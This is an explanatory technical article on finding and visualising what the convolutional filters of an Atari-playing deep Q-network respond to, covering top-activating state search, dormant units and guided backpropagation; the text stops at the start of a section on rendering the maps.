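# Visualising what the convolutional filters of a deep Q-network respond to

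## The network, its filters and the question the method answers

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play a video game from the images on the screen. It takes in the most recent frames and estimates the future reward that each available action will bring. The network has layers of convolutional filters between its input and its output. A filter is a small set of weights that the network slides over its input, and it responds strongly to some local patterns and weakly or not at all to others. Training sets the weights, and no programmer decides which filter will respond to a ball or to the edge of a wall, so anyone who wants to know what a filter responds to has to find out after training.

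A common way to find out what a filter responds to is to highlight the pixels in a game frame that drove its response. Interpreting the resulting image takes some knowledge of what the network receives, what a filter computes and how much of the screen can affect its output.

### Playing Atari from the screen

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent, here the program that plays the game, receives a state, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. It tries to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. In *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues (2017) point out that reward is the agent's only learning signal. In an Atari game, the reward is the change in the score.

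The Q-value of an action a in a state s is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. With correct Q-values, the agent can play well just by taking the action with the highest value. A game has far too many possible screens for a table of Q-values, so a neural network estimates them.

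In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained such networks on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. They trained a separate network for each game, using the same architecture and training settings. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimate Q(s, a) closer to a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value the network estimates for the next state. Each network trained on 50 million frames, about 38 days of play. The DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional human tester's score on 29 of the 49.

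The same error signal that improves the Q-values also shapes the filters. Mnih and his colleagues expected this to push the filters towards features of the game that help in estimating value, which is reasonable for the network as a whole but not guaranteed for any single filter. They also clipped all positive rewards at 1 and all negative rewards at −1, so reward size did not train the network or its filters to distinguish low-scoring targets from high-scoring ones.

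The network's input is a processed version of the game screen. The raw frame is 210×160 pixels in colour. Some objects flicker because the console can draw only a few moving objects at once, so the game shows some on even frames and others on odd ones. To keep these objects visible, the preprocessing takes the brighter value of each pixel over two successive frames. It then keeps only the luminance (greyscale brightness), rescales the image to 84×84, and stacks the last four processed frames into one input of 84×84×4, or 28,224 numbers. The stack gives some information about motion, such as which way a ball is travelling, that a single frame lacks. The agent receives only every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames a second, so the oldest frame in the stack is a fifth of a second behind the newest. For a DQN, "state" means this stack. Because it contains no colour, two objects that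 differ only in hue can be indistinguishable to every filter in the network.

### Filters, feature maps and units

A filter in the first layer has 8×8×4 = 256 weights, one for each pixel in an 8×8 window of each of the four frames. The network lays the window over the top left corner of the stack, multiplies each pixel value by the weight above it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then moves the window four pixels along and does the same again, until it has covered the frame. This operation is convolution, and the distance of each move is the stride. At row i and column j of the resulting grid, counting from zero, the sum is

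z(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(4i + u, 4j + v, c)

where x stands for the pixel values, w for the weights and b for the bias, and the sum runs over the eight rows u, the eight columns v and the four frames c. The last step is the ReLU, or rectifier, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero: a = max(0, z). The grid of values a is the filter's feature map, and each position in it is a unit.

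Suppose a filter has positive weights on the left half of its window and equal negative weights on the right half, the same in all four frames. Over an even grey area the products cancel, so with a bias of zero the response is zero. Over a vertical edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right, the response is large. If the edge is reversed, the sum is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, the same output as for the grey area. Now suppose the weights are positive in the newest frame and negative in the oldest. This filter responds to a bright object that has just arrived in the window, but not to one that has been there in all four frames.

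All units in a feature map share one set of weights, so the filter responds to its pattern anywhere on the screen. The position of the responding unit in the map shows where the pattern is.

Mnih and colleagues used three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters, 160 in all. If the input is N wide, the filter F wide and the stride S, and the filter never hangs over the border, the feature map is (N − F)/S + 1 units wide. The first layer applies 8×8 filters with a stride of 4 to an 84×84 input, so each of its maps has 20×20 units, since (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20. The second layer takes all 32 maps as input and has 4×4 filters with a stride of 2, which gives 9×9 maps, since (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9. The third layer has 3×3 filters with a stride of 1, which gives 7×7 maps, since (9 − 3)/1 + 1 = 7. All 7×7×64 = 3,136 values from the third layer feed into each of 512 further units, and the output layer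 uses those 512 units to compute a Q-value for each action. The number of actions ranges from 4 to 18, depending on the game.

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the frame that can influence it. In the first layer it is the 8-pixel window. A second-layer unit takes input from four neighbouring first-layer units along each axis. Their windows start 4 pixels apart, so the first contributes 8 pixels and each of the other three adds 4, which makes the receptive field 8 + 3×4 = 20 pixels across. Neighbouring second-layer units are two first-layer units apart, or 2×4 = 8 pixels on the frame. A third-layer unit takes input from three second-layer units along each axis, so its receptive field is 20 + 2×8 = 36 pixels across.

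| Layer | Filters | Weights per filter | Stride | Feature map | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8×8×4 = 256 | 4 | 20×20 | 8×8 pixels |
| 2 | 64 | 4×4×32 = 512 | 2 | 9×9 | 20×20 pixels |
| 3 | 64 | 3×3×64 = 576 | 1 | 7×7 | 36×36 pixels |

Along each side of the frame, seven third-layer fields, each starting 8 pixels after the one before, span exactly 84 pixels (6×8 + 36 = 84), and neighbouring fields overlap by 28 pixels. A 36×36 field corresponds to 90 rows and about 69 columns of the original screen, or 18% of the picture, which is large enough to contain several objects. Knowing that a third-layer unit responded, and where it sits in the map, therefore narrows the cause down only to a large patch of screen. Every receptive field also extends through all four frames, so a unit may be responding to an object's past position as well as its present one.

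### Why the first layer is readable and the others are not

Each weight in the first layer multiplies a pixel, so a filter's weights can be printed as four 8×8 grey images, one per frame, to show which arrangement of light and dark raises the filter's output. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) does this for networks trained with several algorithms, including DQN. The networks trained by gradient methods sometimes had filters resembling edge detectors, though never as crisp as those in networks trained on photographs, perhaps because Atari screens are visually much simpler. On Venture, a game that DQN often fails to learn, the filters looked closer to random.

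The four images of a filter often resembled one another, with the strongest weights on the newest frame. To measure this, Such and colleagues examined DQNs on 55 games. They computed the ratio of the average weight on the three past frames to the average weight on the present one, and ranked the games by it. The ranking partly agreed with an earlier study by Dann and colleagues, which had used information theory to identify eight games in which a DQN's actions depend on memory. Six of those eight were among the top twelve in the ranking, and three were among the top four.

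Printing the weights as an image doesn't work well for the second layer. A second-layer filter has 512 weights, and each multiplies the response of some first-layer filter at some position. The image would therefore show a pattern over 32 feature maps, which is hard for a person to interpret. The ReLU between the layers also prevents their weights from being combined into a single template in pixels. Without it, each second-layer unit would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum, so each filter would reduce to one 20×20×4 template that could be printed like a first-layer filter. With the ReLU, each of the 512 first-layer units feeding a second-layer unit either passes its value on or outputs zero, depending on the frame. The effective template changes whenever any of these units switches on or off.

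For a particular frame, however, the pattern of switches is fixed, and the gradient gives the template that applies there. The gradient consists of the rate, for each pixel, at which the unit's response changes when that pixel changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains the idea with a linear model, in which a score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, and the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient in a single backward pass from the response to the pixels.

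The weights alone show what a first-layer filter responds to, but for a filter in a higher layer one can only ask which pixels affect its activation in a given state. The obvious state to choose is the one that activates the filter most, since the filter is certainly responding to something there.

### The method in brief

The method first runs the trained agent, records the frame stacks that occur in play, and finds the one that gives the chosen filter its highest score. It then traces that response back to the pixels by guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient computation that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. This produces a saliency map, an image that gives each pixel a value for its influence on the response. Finally, the method blends the map with the frame to show which objects the influential pixels belong to.

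A viewer who sees a ball light up in the result will probably conclude that the filter detects the ball and that the agent uses it to follow the ball. This conclusion depends on three conditions. The map must reflect the filter and not just the outlines in the frame. The highest-scoring state must resemble the many other states in which the filter responds. The later layers must also use the filter's output to compute the Q-values, and no step of the procedure tests this.

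### From image classifiers to game-playing networks

The parts of the method come from research on networks that classify photographs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) noted that researchers commonly visualised features but mostly stopped at the first layer, for the reason given above. Erhan and colleagues had proposed a way round this in 2009, starting from an arbitrary image and adjusting it until a unit responded as strongly as possible. Zeiler and Fergus objected that this approach needs a carefully chosen starting point and doesn't show how much the pattern can vary before the unit stops responding. They used real images instead. For each feature map, they found the nine strongest activations in a validation set of photographs and projected each one down to pixels with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers in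 reverse and applies the same filters flipped.

They showed the projections beside the image patches that had caused them, and the pairing was informative. In one case from the fifth layer the nine patches appeared to have little in common, while the projections picked out the grass in the background of each. Across the layers they saw a progression, from corners and edges in the second through textures in the third to dog faces and whole objects further up. The pictures had a practical use as well. In an earlier network, whose first layer moved its filters four pixels at a time, they saw artefacts that they blamed on the large stride. They shortened it to two and made the filters smaller, and classification improved. (The first layer of a DQN also has a stride of four.)

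Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to the image's pixels and displayed the magnitudes as a saliency map. They also showed that the deconvnet and the gradient are nearly the same computation and differ only at the ReLU. The gradient blocks the backward signal wherever the unit was off in the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet blocks it wherever the backward signal is negative. In 2014 Springenberg and colleagues combined the two rules in guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal in either case.

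The deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus depends on the particular image mainly through pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The deconvnet records the positions of those values and reuses them. A DQN has no pooling layers, so a deconvnet started from one of its units would produce the same pattern for every state, varying only in strength with the unit's response. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both depend on which units were on, so their patterns can differ from state to state.

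Researchers studying game-playing networks adopted these tools more slowly. Mnih and colleagues examined their network's last hidden layer with t-SNE, which places similar states near one another on a flat map but doesn't show what single filters respond to. In 2016, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor used gradients to show which pixels mattered most to a DQN's decisions. The software that Such and colleagues released searches an agent's recorded play for the image patches that most strongly activate a chosen filter. It crops these patches to the filter's receptive field but doesn't trace the activation back to individual pixels. DQNViz, a visual analytics system by Wang and colleagues for inspecting how a DQN trains, dates from the same period.

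The move from photographs to games changed what researchers search. A validation set of photographs exists before the network does and is the same for every network tested on it, whereas a game-playing agent produces its own states by playing. If the agent never reaches the second level of a game, it supplies no frames from that level, and a filter that responds most to a pattern found only there will appear to respond most to something else.

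## Finding the frame stack that excites a filter most

The search for a top-activating state needs a trained network and a pool of recorded states. For each filter it returns the k states on which the filter scored highest. Zeiler and Fergus kept nine per feature map, and nine is a convenient number for a DQN too. The steps are:

1. Run the agent and save every frame with its episode number and time step. Each time step gives one state, the stack of the last four frames.
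2. Feed one state through the three convolutional layers. This produces the feature maps of all 160 filters at once.
3. Reduce each map to a single score, for instance its largest value, and note the row and column of that value.
4. Compare each score with the lowest one in that filter's list of the best k. If the new score is higher, add it to the list with its episode, time step, row and column, and drop the lowest.
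5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every state in the pool.

The search needs one forward pass per state, however many filters it covers. A pass through the convolutional layers of a DQN takes about 7.7 million multiplications (3.3 million in the first layer, 2.7 million in the second and 1.8 million in the third), so a pool of 10,000 states takes 77 billion, which a graphics card can do in seconds. The search can skip the 512 units and the Q-values that come after the third layer.

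Memory is the tighter constraint. The maps for one state hold 21,120 values, or 84 kilobytes at four bytes each, so the maps for a million states take 84 gigabytes. The running list avoids this because it holds only 160 × 9 = 1,440 short entries. A million frames take 7 gigabytes if the program stores each frame once and reassembles the stacks as needed, or 28 gigabytes if it saves every stack whole.

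The row and column of the peak show where on the screen to look. A second-layer unit in row i of its map covers pixel rows 8i to 8i + 19, and a third-layer unit in row i covers rows 8i to 8i + 35. The same holds for columns, so a third-layer peak at row 3, column 5 covers pixel rows 24 to 59 and columns 40 to 75. The position can be informative in itself. For example, Such and colleagues found a first-layer filter that always peaked at the same place on the screen.

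### Scoring a feature map

The two usual scores are the maximum and the mean over the positions of the map. With a(i, j) again standing for the value after the ReLU, and P for the number of positions, they are:

maximum score = max a(i, j)

mean score = (1/P) Σ a(i, j)

The maximum and the mean of a filter's map can rank the same two states in opposite orders. For example, a third-layer filter, whose map has 7×7 = 49 positions, might respond to state A with 9.0 at one position and 0 everywhere else, and to state B with 1.0 at 30 positions and 0 at the other 19. The maximum ranks A higher, at 9.0 to 1.0, but the mean ranks B higher, at 30/49 = 0.61 to 9/49 = 0.18.

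The maximum suits filters for single small objects, such as a ball. The mean favours states in which the pattern fills much of the screen or occurs many times, such as a full wall of bricks. The maximum also identifies a single unit, which is an obvious place to start tracing in the next step of the method, whereas every active position contributes to the mean.

The architecture determines which score is closer to what the rest of the network receives. In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) added global average pooling to Atari agents. This replaces each map of the last convolutional layer with its mean, so the later layers receive only the mean from each of that layer's filters. An ordinary DQN has a separate weight from each of a map's 49 positions to each of the 512 units in the next layer, so neither score matches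 what those units receive.

One can also score the map before the ReLU. This hardly matters for the maximum, because the ReLU only changes a negative maximum to zero, so the ranking stays the same among all states in which the filter fires. It matters much more for the mean. Suppose that in state A the sum is 9 at one position and −1 at each of the other 48, and that in a third state, C, it is −0.1 at every position. Before the ReLU, the mean is (9 − 48)/49 = −0.80 for A and −0.1 for C, so C ranks higher although the filter doesn't fire in it at all. A mean should therefore use the values after the ReLU.

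### What goes into the pool

A filter's top-activating states are the top only among the states searched, which can come from several sources. A DQN trains on random batches drawn from a replay memory, a store of recent experience. This memory is a convenient pool to search because it already exists at the end of training, but its states come from successive versions of the agent. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) by default uses a memory of one million steps and trains for ten million, so the final memory covers the last tenth of training.

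The memory also contains states reached through exploration. During training the agent sometimes picks a random action, with a probability of 0.01 in Sokar and colleagues' settings, which they lower to 0.001 for evaluation. Random moves lead to situations that the trained agent would avoid, such as a paddle far from the ball. This makes the pool more varied, but the state that excites the filter most may then be one that hardly ever occurs in the agent's normal play.

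If the agent makes almost no random moves, separate evaluation episodes may be nearly identical, since a deterministic game gives the same screens for the same actions. Sticky actions reduce this problem by making the game, with some probability, repeat the agent's previous action instead of the new one.

*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) shows how much the choice of screens can change a measurement. Its encoder has three convolutional layers with fixed random weights. Norton measured how far the encoder's average output lies from zero, divided by how much the output varies between screens. For six encoders on 50,000 Breakout screens from random play, this ratio was between 13.0 and 18.5. Adding 50,000 screens from expert play lowered it to between 2.8 and 3.1. Random play evidently produces screens that look much alike, so a search restricted to them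 would have little to choose from.

A pool of states must be large to include rare screens. Suppose a filter responds most to something that appears in one state in 10,000. If the states were independent draws, a pool of n states would miss it with probability 0.9999ⁿ, which is 78% for 2,500 states, 37% for 10,000 and under 1% for 50,000. Such and colleagues recorded 2,500 time steps per trained agent, so their pools will often lack screens this rare. Real pools miss rare screens more often than this calculation predicts, because neighbouring states are far from independent.

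Comparing filters between early and late training requires running every saved version of the network on the same pool of states. If each version supplies its own states, a filter's top state can change because the weights changed or only because the screens did.

Some programs fill the missing frames in an episode's first stacks with black. A filter that compares new frames with old ones may respond more strongly to the change from black than to anything in the game. Leaving out the first three stacks of each episode avoids this.

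### Near-duplicates

Consecutive states share three of their four frames. Even states with no frame in common can look almost the same, since four steps of play last only about a quarter of a second. If an object that excites the filter stays on the screen for one second, it appears in about 15 consecutive states, and all nine states in the list may come from that second. This doesn't affect the single best state, but the other eight then add little to it.

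A simple remedy is to require states from the same episode to lie at least g steps apart in the list, and to keep the higher-scoring of any two that are closer. Applying this rule during the search can lose good entries. Suppose the gap is 15 and a filter scores 5 at step 0, 6 at step 10 and 7 at step 20. The second state replaces the first and the third replaces the second, so only step 20 survives, although step 0 is far enough from it to stay. Saving all the scores and selecting from the highest down after the search avoids this problem. The scores take 640 bytes per state for 160 filters, and saving them makes it possible to change k or the gap without another search.

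Allowing only one state per episode is stricter and needs no gap, but if every episode opens with the same screen, the list can fill with nine copies of it. Comparing the images directly would catch these duplicates, but whole frames are a poor basis for comparison. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked up the nearest recorded frame by squared pixel difference and found the match not very meaningful, because the background dominates the sum. Comparing only the pixels in the peak unit's receptive field reduces this problem, especially in the first two layers, where the field is small.

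### Filters that never fire

Some filters output zero at every position in every state of the pool. All states then tie, and a program that doesn't check for this will return the first one with no sign that the result is meaningless. The search should report that such a filter has no top-activating state. Scoring states by the filter's values before the ReLU would still find the state in which it came closest to firing, but the ReLU would block any attempt to trace the filter's output back to the pixels.

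Sokar and colleagues measured how inactivity develops during training. They give unit i in a layer of H units the score

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / [(1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)|]

where h is the unit's activation and E the average over a set of states x. The average score in a layer is 1. They call a unit dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ, and with τ = 0 this means that it never fired on those states. They studied DQNs with the standard 32, 64 and 64 filters on 17 Atari games, with five training runs per game. Their closer analysis used mainly Demon Attack and Asterix with τ = 0, and the share of dormant units rose steadily throughout training.

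To find the cause, they first trained an image classifier on 10,000 photographs. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the number rose, with a jump at each shuffle. A DQN's training targets also keep changing, since they depend on the network's own estimates. The number still rose when the agent learned from a fixed set of recorded play, but it fell when they also fixed the targets. Changing targets therefore seem to matter much more than changing screens. More training updates per step of play also produced more dormant units. Replacing the ReLU with a function that passes 1% of a negative value reduced the number only slightly.

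Removing the dormant units during training did not hurt the agents' scores, so a missing picture for a filter that never fires is probably no great loss. But a search should skip only filters with a dormancy score of exactly zero, because a higher threshold can exclude filters that respond strongly but rarely. For example, if a third-layer filter responds with 9.0 at one of its 49 positions in one state out of 100, and with zero everywhere else, its average activation is 9/4,900 = 0.0018. If the layer's average is 0.1, the filter's score is 0.018. That is below the threshold of 0.025 that Sokar and colleagues used by default, yet the filter has a clear top-activating state.

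These counts cover all layers, and later work suggests that most dormant units are outside the convolutional layers. Sokar and Castro made every layer of an Atari agent four times wider and found many dormant units in the fully connected layers but few in the convolutional ones. Their agent used a deeper network than a DQN. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, examined each layer in agents for Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They found few dormant units in the first convolutional layer but more in the blocks soon after it, so filters above the first layer can still be dormant.

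Norton offers a reason why units die, based on the first trained layer after the frozen encoder. A ReLU unit is on for states on one side of a boundary and off for those on the other. If a game's screen is bright and mostly unchanging, its states lie close together and far from zero, so they usually all fall on the same side of a randomly placed boundary. The unit is then always on or always off, and if it is always off it gets no training signal. In Pong, only 3 to 6 of the layer's 64 units stayed alive on the normal screens, but 59 to 63 did when Norton subtracted the average screen from every input. Something similar could happen to a DQN's first filters, which also receive brightness values that are never negative, though Norton did not test trained filters. However, a first-layer filter is applied to 400 patches of every state, so it has many more chances to fire than a unit that gets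 one input per state.

Other researchers have questioned whether activation is the right measure. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, used the size of the gradient that reaches a unit. They prove that a ReLU unit with zero average activation also has zero gradient, so in a plain network like a DQN an activation check finds every filter that has stopped firing. The two measures can disagree in networks with normalisation layers, other activation functions or branches that merge. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a unit as silent only if both its activation and its gradient vanish. It uses the gradient of the network's output, because an active unit can get a zero gradient from the training loss.

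All of these definitions depend on the inputs tested, so a filter that is silent on one pool of inputs may fire on another. A first-layer filter can be checked without a pool. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the largest sum it can produce is its bias plus all its positive weights. If that total is zero or less, no screen can make the filter fire.

### Building an input instead of searching for one

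The approach that Erhan and colleagues proposed in 2009 goes by the name of gradient ascent. For a DQN, it starts with random noise in all four frames and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the filter's response:

x ← x + η · ∂z/∂x

Here η is the step size and z is the sum before the ReLU. The step uses z rather than the ReLU's output because the output's gradient is zero whenever the filter is off. The program repeats the step until the response stops rising. First-layer filters don't need this procedure, because their best input is white where the weight is positive and black where it is negative.

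The result tends to be noisy for higher layers. Such and colleagues shifted the image by a few pixels at random between steps and, for some images, penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. For third-layer filters in Seaquest, a submarine game, they got shapes resembling game objects, some of which blinked from frame to frame. Other images were hard to interpret alone. One made little sense until a search of recorded play showed that its filter responded most when the submarine was near the surface.

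Rupprecht and colleagues had less success when they applied gradient ascent to the Q-values of a DQN. They tried blurring, rotation, scaling, cropping and other common ways of keeping the image realistic, but the images stayed far from anything the game could display. Such and colleagues also found nothing interpretable when they maximised a DQN's Q-values. These findings don't contradict the results on filters, because a Q-value depends on the entire network.

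As a remedy, Rupprecht and colleagues trained a second network to generate game frames, using 10,000 frames recorded from an agent that moved at random a tenth of the time. They then searched the generator's outputs for states that maximised a chosen quantity. In a driving simulator, 73% of the generated states differed from their closest training frame in more than a fifth of the pixels, so the method goes beyond the recorded frames. In Seaquest, the images generated for every action included states with little oxygen left, even for actions that would not take the submarine up for air. This suggested that the agent had not learned to surface, and in test games it did mostly die by suffocation. The recorded frames could have shown the same flaw, but a handful of generated images was much quicker to review.

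The generator can also lose details that the agent needs. When agents played from reconstructions instead of the real screen, the average score in Pong stayed at 14, but in Q*bert it fell from 64 to 31. The visualisation of a filter that responds to a lost detail would be misleading.

Searching recorded play finds a frame stack that really occurred, so one can look at the frames before and after it, see what the agent did next and check the Q-values. But a real screen contains many things at once, most of which may have nothing to do with the filter's response. Gradient ascent adds no irrelevant scenery and isn't limited by gaps in the recorded play, but it can produce different images from different starting noise and may exploit pixel patterns that never appear in a game. If the constructed input excites a filter far more than the best recorded state, the recorded play may be missing an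 important kind of screen, or the game may have no such screen. More varied play may turn up the missing screen, but failing to find it doesn't prove that it cannot occur.

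## Tracing the response back to pixels and blending the map with the frame

For each filter, the search returns a frame stack, a score and the position of the unit that responded most. The trace starts at that unit and passes a signal back through the layers until every pixel in the stack has a value. At each convolution, it multiplies the signal at a unit by each of the unit's weights and sends each product to the input connected by that weight. An input that feeds several units receives the sum of their products. The trace ignores the bias because it doesn't depend on the input. There is a ReLU between each convolution and the next, and the tracing methods differ only in how they pass the signal back through it.

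### Three rules at the ReLU

Let z be the value that entered the ReLU on the way up, and R the signal that reaches it on the way down. A square bracket stands for 1 if the condition inside it holds and for 0 if it doesn't. The signal that continues downwards is then:

plain gradient: R · [z > 0]

deconvnet: R · [R > 0]

guided backpropagation: R · [z > 0] · [R > 0]

The plain gradient doesn't pass through units that were off, because a tiny change to the pixels would leave them at zero. The deconvnet removes negative signals because Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a feature map has no negative values after the ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of it shouldn't have any either.

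Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, devised the combined rule for a network without pooling layers, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The deconvnet gave clear patterns for the first three layers of this network but no recognisable structure higher up. They explained that a filter in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, which a single fixed picture can show, whereas a filter in a high layer responds to many, so its picture has to depend on the particular image. To compare the methods more fairly, they replaced the trained network's strides with pooling layers, which gave the deconvnet the recorded positions it relies on, and also tested a network that had used pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation produced cleaner pictures in both cases.

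Springenberg and his colleagues judged the pictures by eye, but a clean picture can still be wrong about the filter, a possibility other researchers have since tested. In their course slides, *Visual Explainability in Machine Learning*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023) call the rule non-intuitive and justify it only by the better pictures it gives. Springenberg and his colleagues note that the result is an "imputed" gradient, not a true one, so a value of 2 in a guided map doesn't mean that the response rises by 2 for each unit of brightness.

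### A worked example

Take an input of three pixels, x = (3, 1, 2), and three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 2

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃) = 3

h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = 0

The target is 2h₁ − h₂ + 4h₃ = 4 − 3 + 0 = 1. In a DQN, the hidden units would belong to the first layer and the target to the second. The signal passed back from the target to the three ReLUs is (2, −1, 4), the target's weights.

| Rule | Signal below the ReLUs of h₁, h₂, h₃ | Map for x₁, x₂, x₃ |
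|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −3, −1) |
| Deconvnet | (2, 0, 4) | (−2, 2, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation keeps only the 2 at h₁. Since h₁ has a weight of 1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂, the map is 2 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. The plain gradient correctly measures how small changes in the pixels affect the target. Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the target by 0.2, raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.3, and raising x₃ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, which are exactly the rates the gradient gives. The deconvnet has the wrong sign for both x₁ and x₂ because it passes a signal of 4 through h₃, although h₃ was off.

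Guided backpropagation gets the signs of x₁ and x₂ right, but its map shows x₃, a pixel that suppresses the target, as having no effect. This pixel affects the target only through h₂, which has a negative weight in the target, so the rule blocks its gradient.

Even the plain gradient is correct only for small changes. If x₂ rises above x₁, h₁ switches off and h₃ switches on, and the slope for x₂ changes from −3 to +3. Removing a ball from the screen greatly changes the pixels it covered, so no map of this kind shows how the filter would respond to the frame without the ball.

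### What the guided rule leaves out

A pixel can have a positive value in a guided map only if at least one path connects it to the target through active ReLUs and positive weights alone. Guided backpropagation removes negative signals at each ReLU, so the signals that reach the pixel from the first-layer units are never negative. The pixel's value can therefore be positive only if some active unit sends it a positive signal through a positive weight. The same argument applies to that unit's signal, and so on up to the target. Such a path doesn't guarantee a positive value, because negative contributions from other paths can outweigh it.

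*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains its maps through such paths and uses a variant that also requires the last step, from the first hidden layer to the pixel, to be positive. In the worked example, that variant would drop x₂ and leave (2, 0, 0). Standard guided backpropagation applies no ReLU after passing the signal back through the first layer's weights, so negative values remain in its maps.

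Guided backpropagation can also erase pixels that raise the response. Suppose a bright pixel excites a first-layer unit, that unit suppresses a second-layer unit, and the second-layer unit suppresses the target. If both units are on, brightening the pixel raises the target by weakening the second-layer unit. The plain gradient multiplies the two negative weights and gives the pixel a positive value. Guided backpropagation sets the negative signal at the second-layer unit to zero, so the pixel gets zero unless another path reaches it. A third-layer filter in a DQN can depend on pixels in this way.

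Some filters may get a blank map. Suppose a second-layer filter has a bias of 5 and no positive weights. Its response peaks at 5 where all the first-layer units that feed it are off, for instance over an empty patch of background, but its guided map is blank in every state. A strong response with a blank map may therefore come from a filter that detects the absence of something, though a programming error could produce the same result.

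### Where the trace starts

Springenberg and colleagues pass the image forward to the chosen layer, set every activation except one to zero, and trace that one back to the pixels. If the image was found by searching for the filter's maximum activation, that maximum is the one to keep. The resulting map is confined to that unit's receptive field, so non-zero values outside the field mean the program is tracing more than one unit or has a bug.

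The starting signal can be 1, as for a gradient, or the unit's response, as in the deconvnet. Under all three rules the map scales with this signal, so starting from a response of 12 gives the same pattern as starting from 1, with every value 12 times as large. Starting from the response is useful because the strength of the map then reflects how strongly the filter responded.

If the search used the mean score, the trace should start from the whole feature map, with the same signal at every active position. The resulting pixel map can have values anywhere on the screen and will include every copy of the pattern, such as all the enemies in a row, but it doesn't show which pixels excited which unit.

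With the plain gradient, the map for the whole feature map equals the sum of the maps for its units. This isn't true of guided backpropagation, because it blocks negative signals after the units' contributions have been added together. For example, two units of a second-layer filter may take input from the same first-layer unit, the first with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of −2. Traced separately, the first passes a signal of 1 down to the pixels and the second passes nothing. Traced together, they give the first-layer unit a signal of −1, which is blocked, so the pixels below it lose their highlight. A guided map of a whole feature map can therefore lack pixels that are prominent in the map of its strongest unit.

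### How much of the frame enters the map

The response of a first-layer unit before the ReLU is a weighted sum of pixels, so its gradient consists of the weights:

∂z(i, j) / ∂x(4i + u, 4j + v, c) = w(u, v, c)

The gradient is zero for every pixel outside the unit's window, so the map is a copy of the filter's 256 weights, placed where the filter fired. For a unit at row 5, column 7, the weights fall on pixel rows 20 to 27 and columns 28 to 35. All three rules give the same map, whatever the frame contains, because no ReLU lies between the filter and the pixels.

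For a first-layer filter, the trace therefore adds only a position to a plot of the weights, and the search had already found that position. Blending the map with the frame can still mislead. If a filter has positive weights on the left half of its window and negative weights of the same size on the right, its map in absolute values is an evenly lit 8×8 square. When the top-activating state has the ball inside that window, the blend highlights both the ball and the background around it. The same square would appear if the window contained the edge of a wall instead.

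For a second-layer unit, one layer of ReLUs lies in between, and the guided map is a sum over the 512 first-layer units that feed it:

G = Σ max(0, w₂) · [z₁ > 0] · (weights of the first-layer filter, placed on that unit's window)

Here w₂ is the second-layer filter's weight on the first-layer unit, and z₁ is that unit's value before its ReLU. The map is an overlay of first-layer filters, and the frame determines only which of the 512 copies are included. A third-layer unit has two layers of ReLUs below it, with 3×3×64 = 576 second-layer units and 8×8×32 = 2,048 first-layer units in its receptive field, so the frame can alter its map through 2,624 ReLUs.

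The frame affects the map only through these switches, not directly through pixel brightness. For example, if all the network's biases were zero, doubling the brightness of every pixel would double the response but leave the switches unchanged, so a trace that starts from 1 would give exactly the same map for both frames.

The architecture also affects the map, because pixels in the middle of a receptive field have more paths to the unit than those at its edge. For a given pair of filters in the first and second layers, a pixel in the corner of a third-layer unit's field has one path to the unit, while a pixel in the centre has 16. If all the weights were similar and all the units were on, the map would be a bright blob in the middle of the field whatever the frame contained, so a highlight near the centre is weaker evidence of a specific feature than one near the edge.

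### From signed values to one picture

The trace gives a signed value for every pixel of the stack, and turning these values into a picture takes several decisions.

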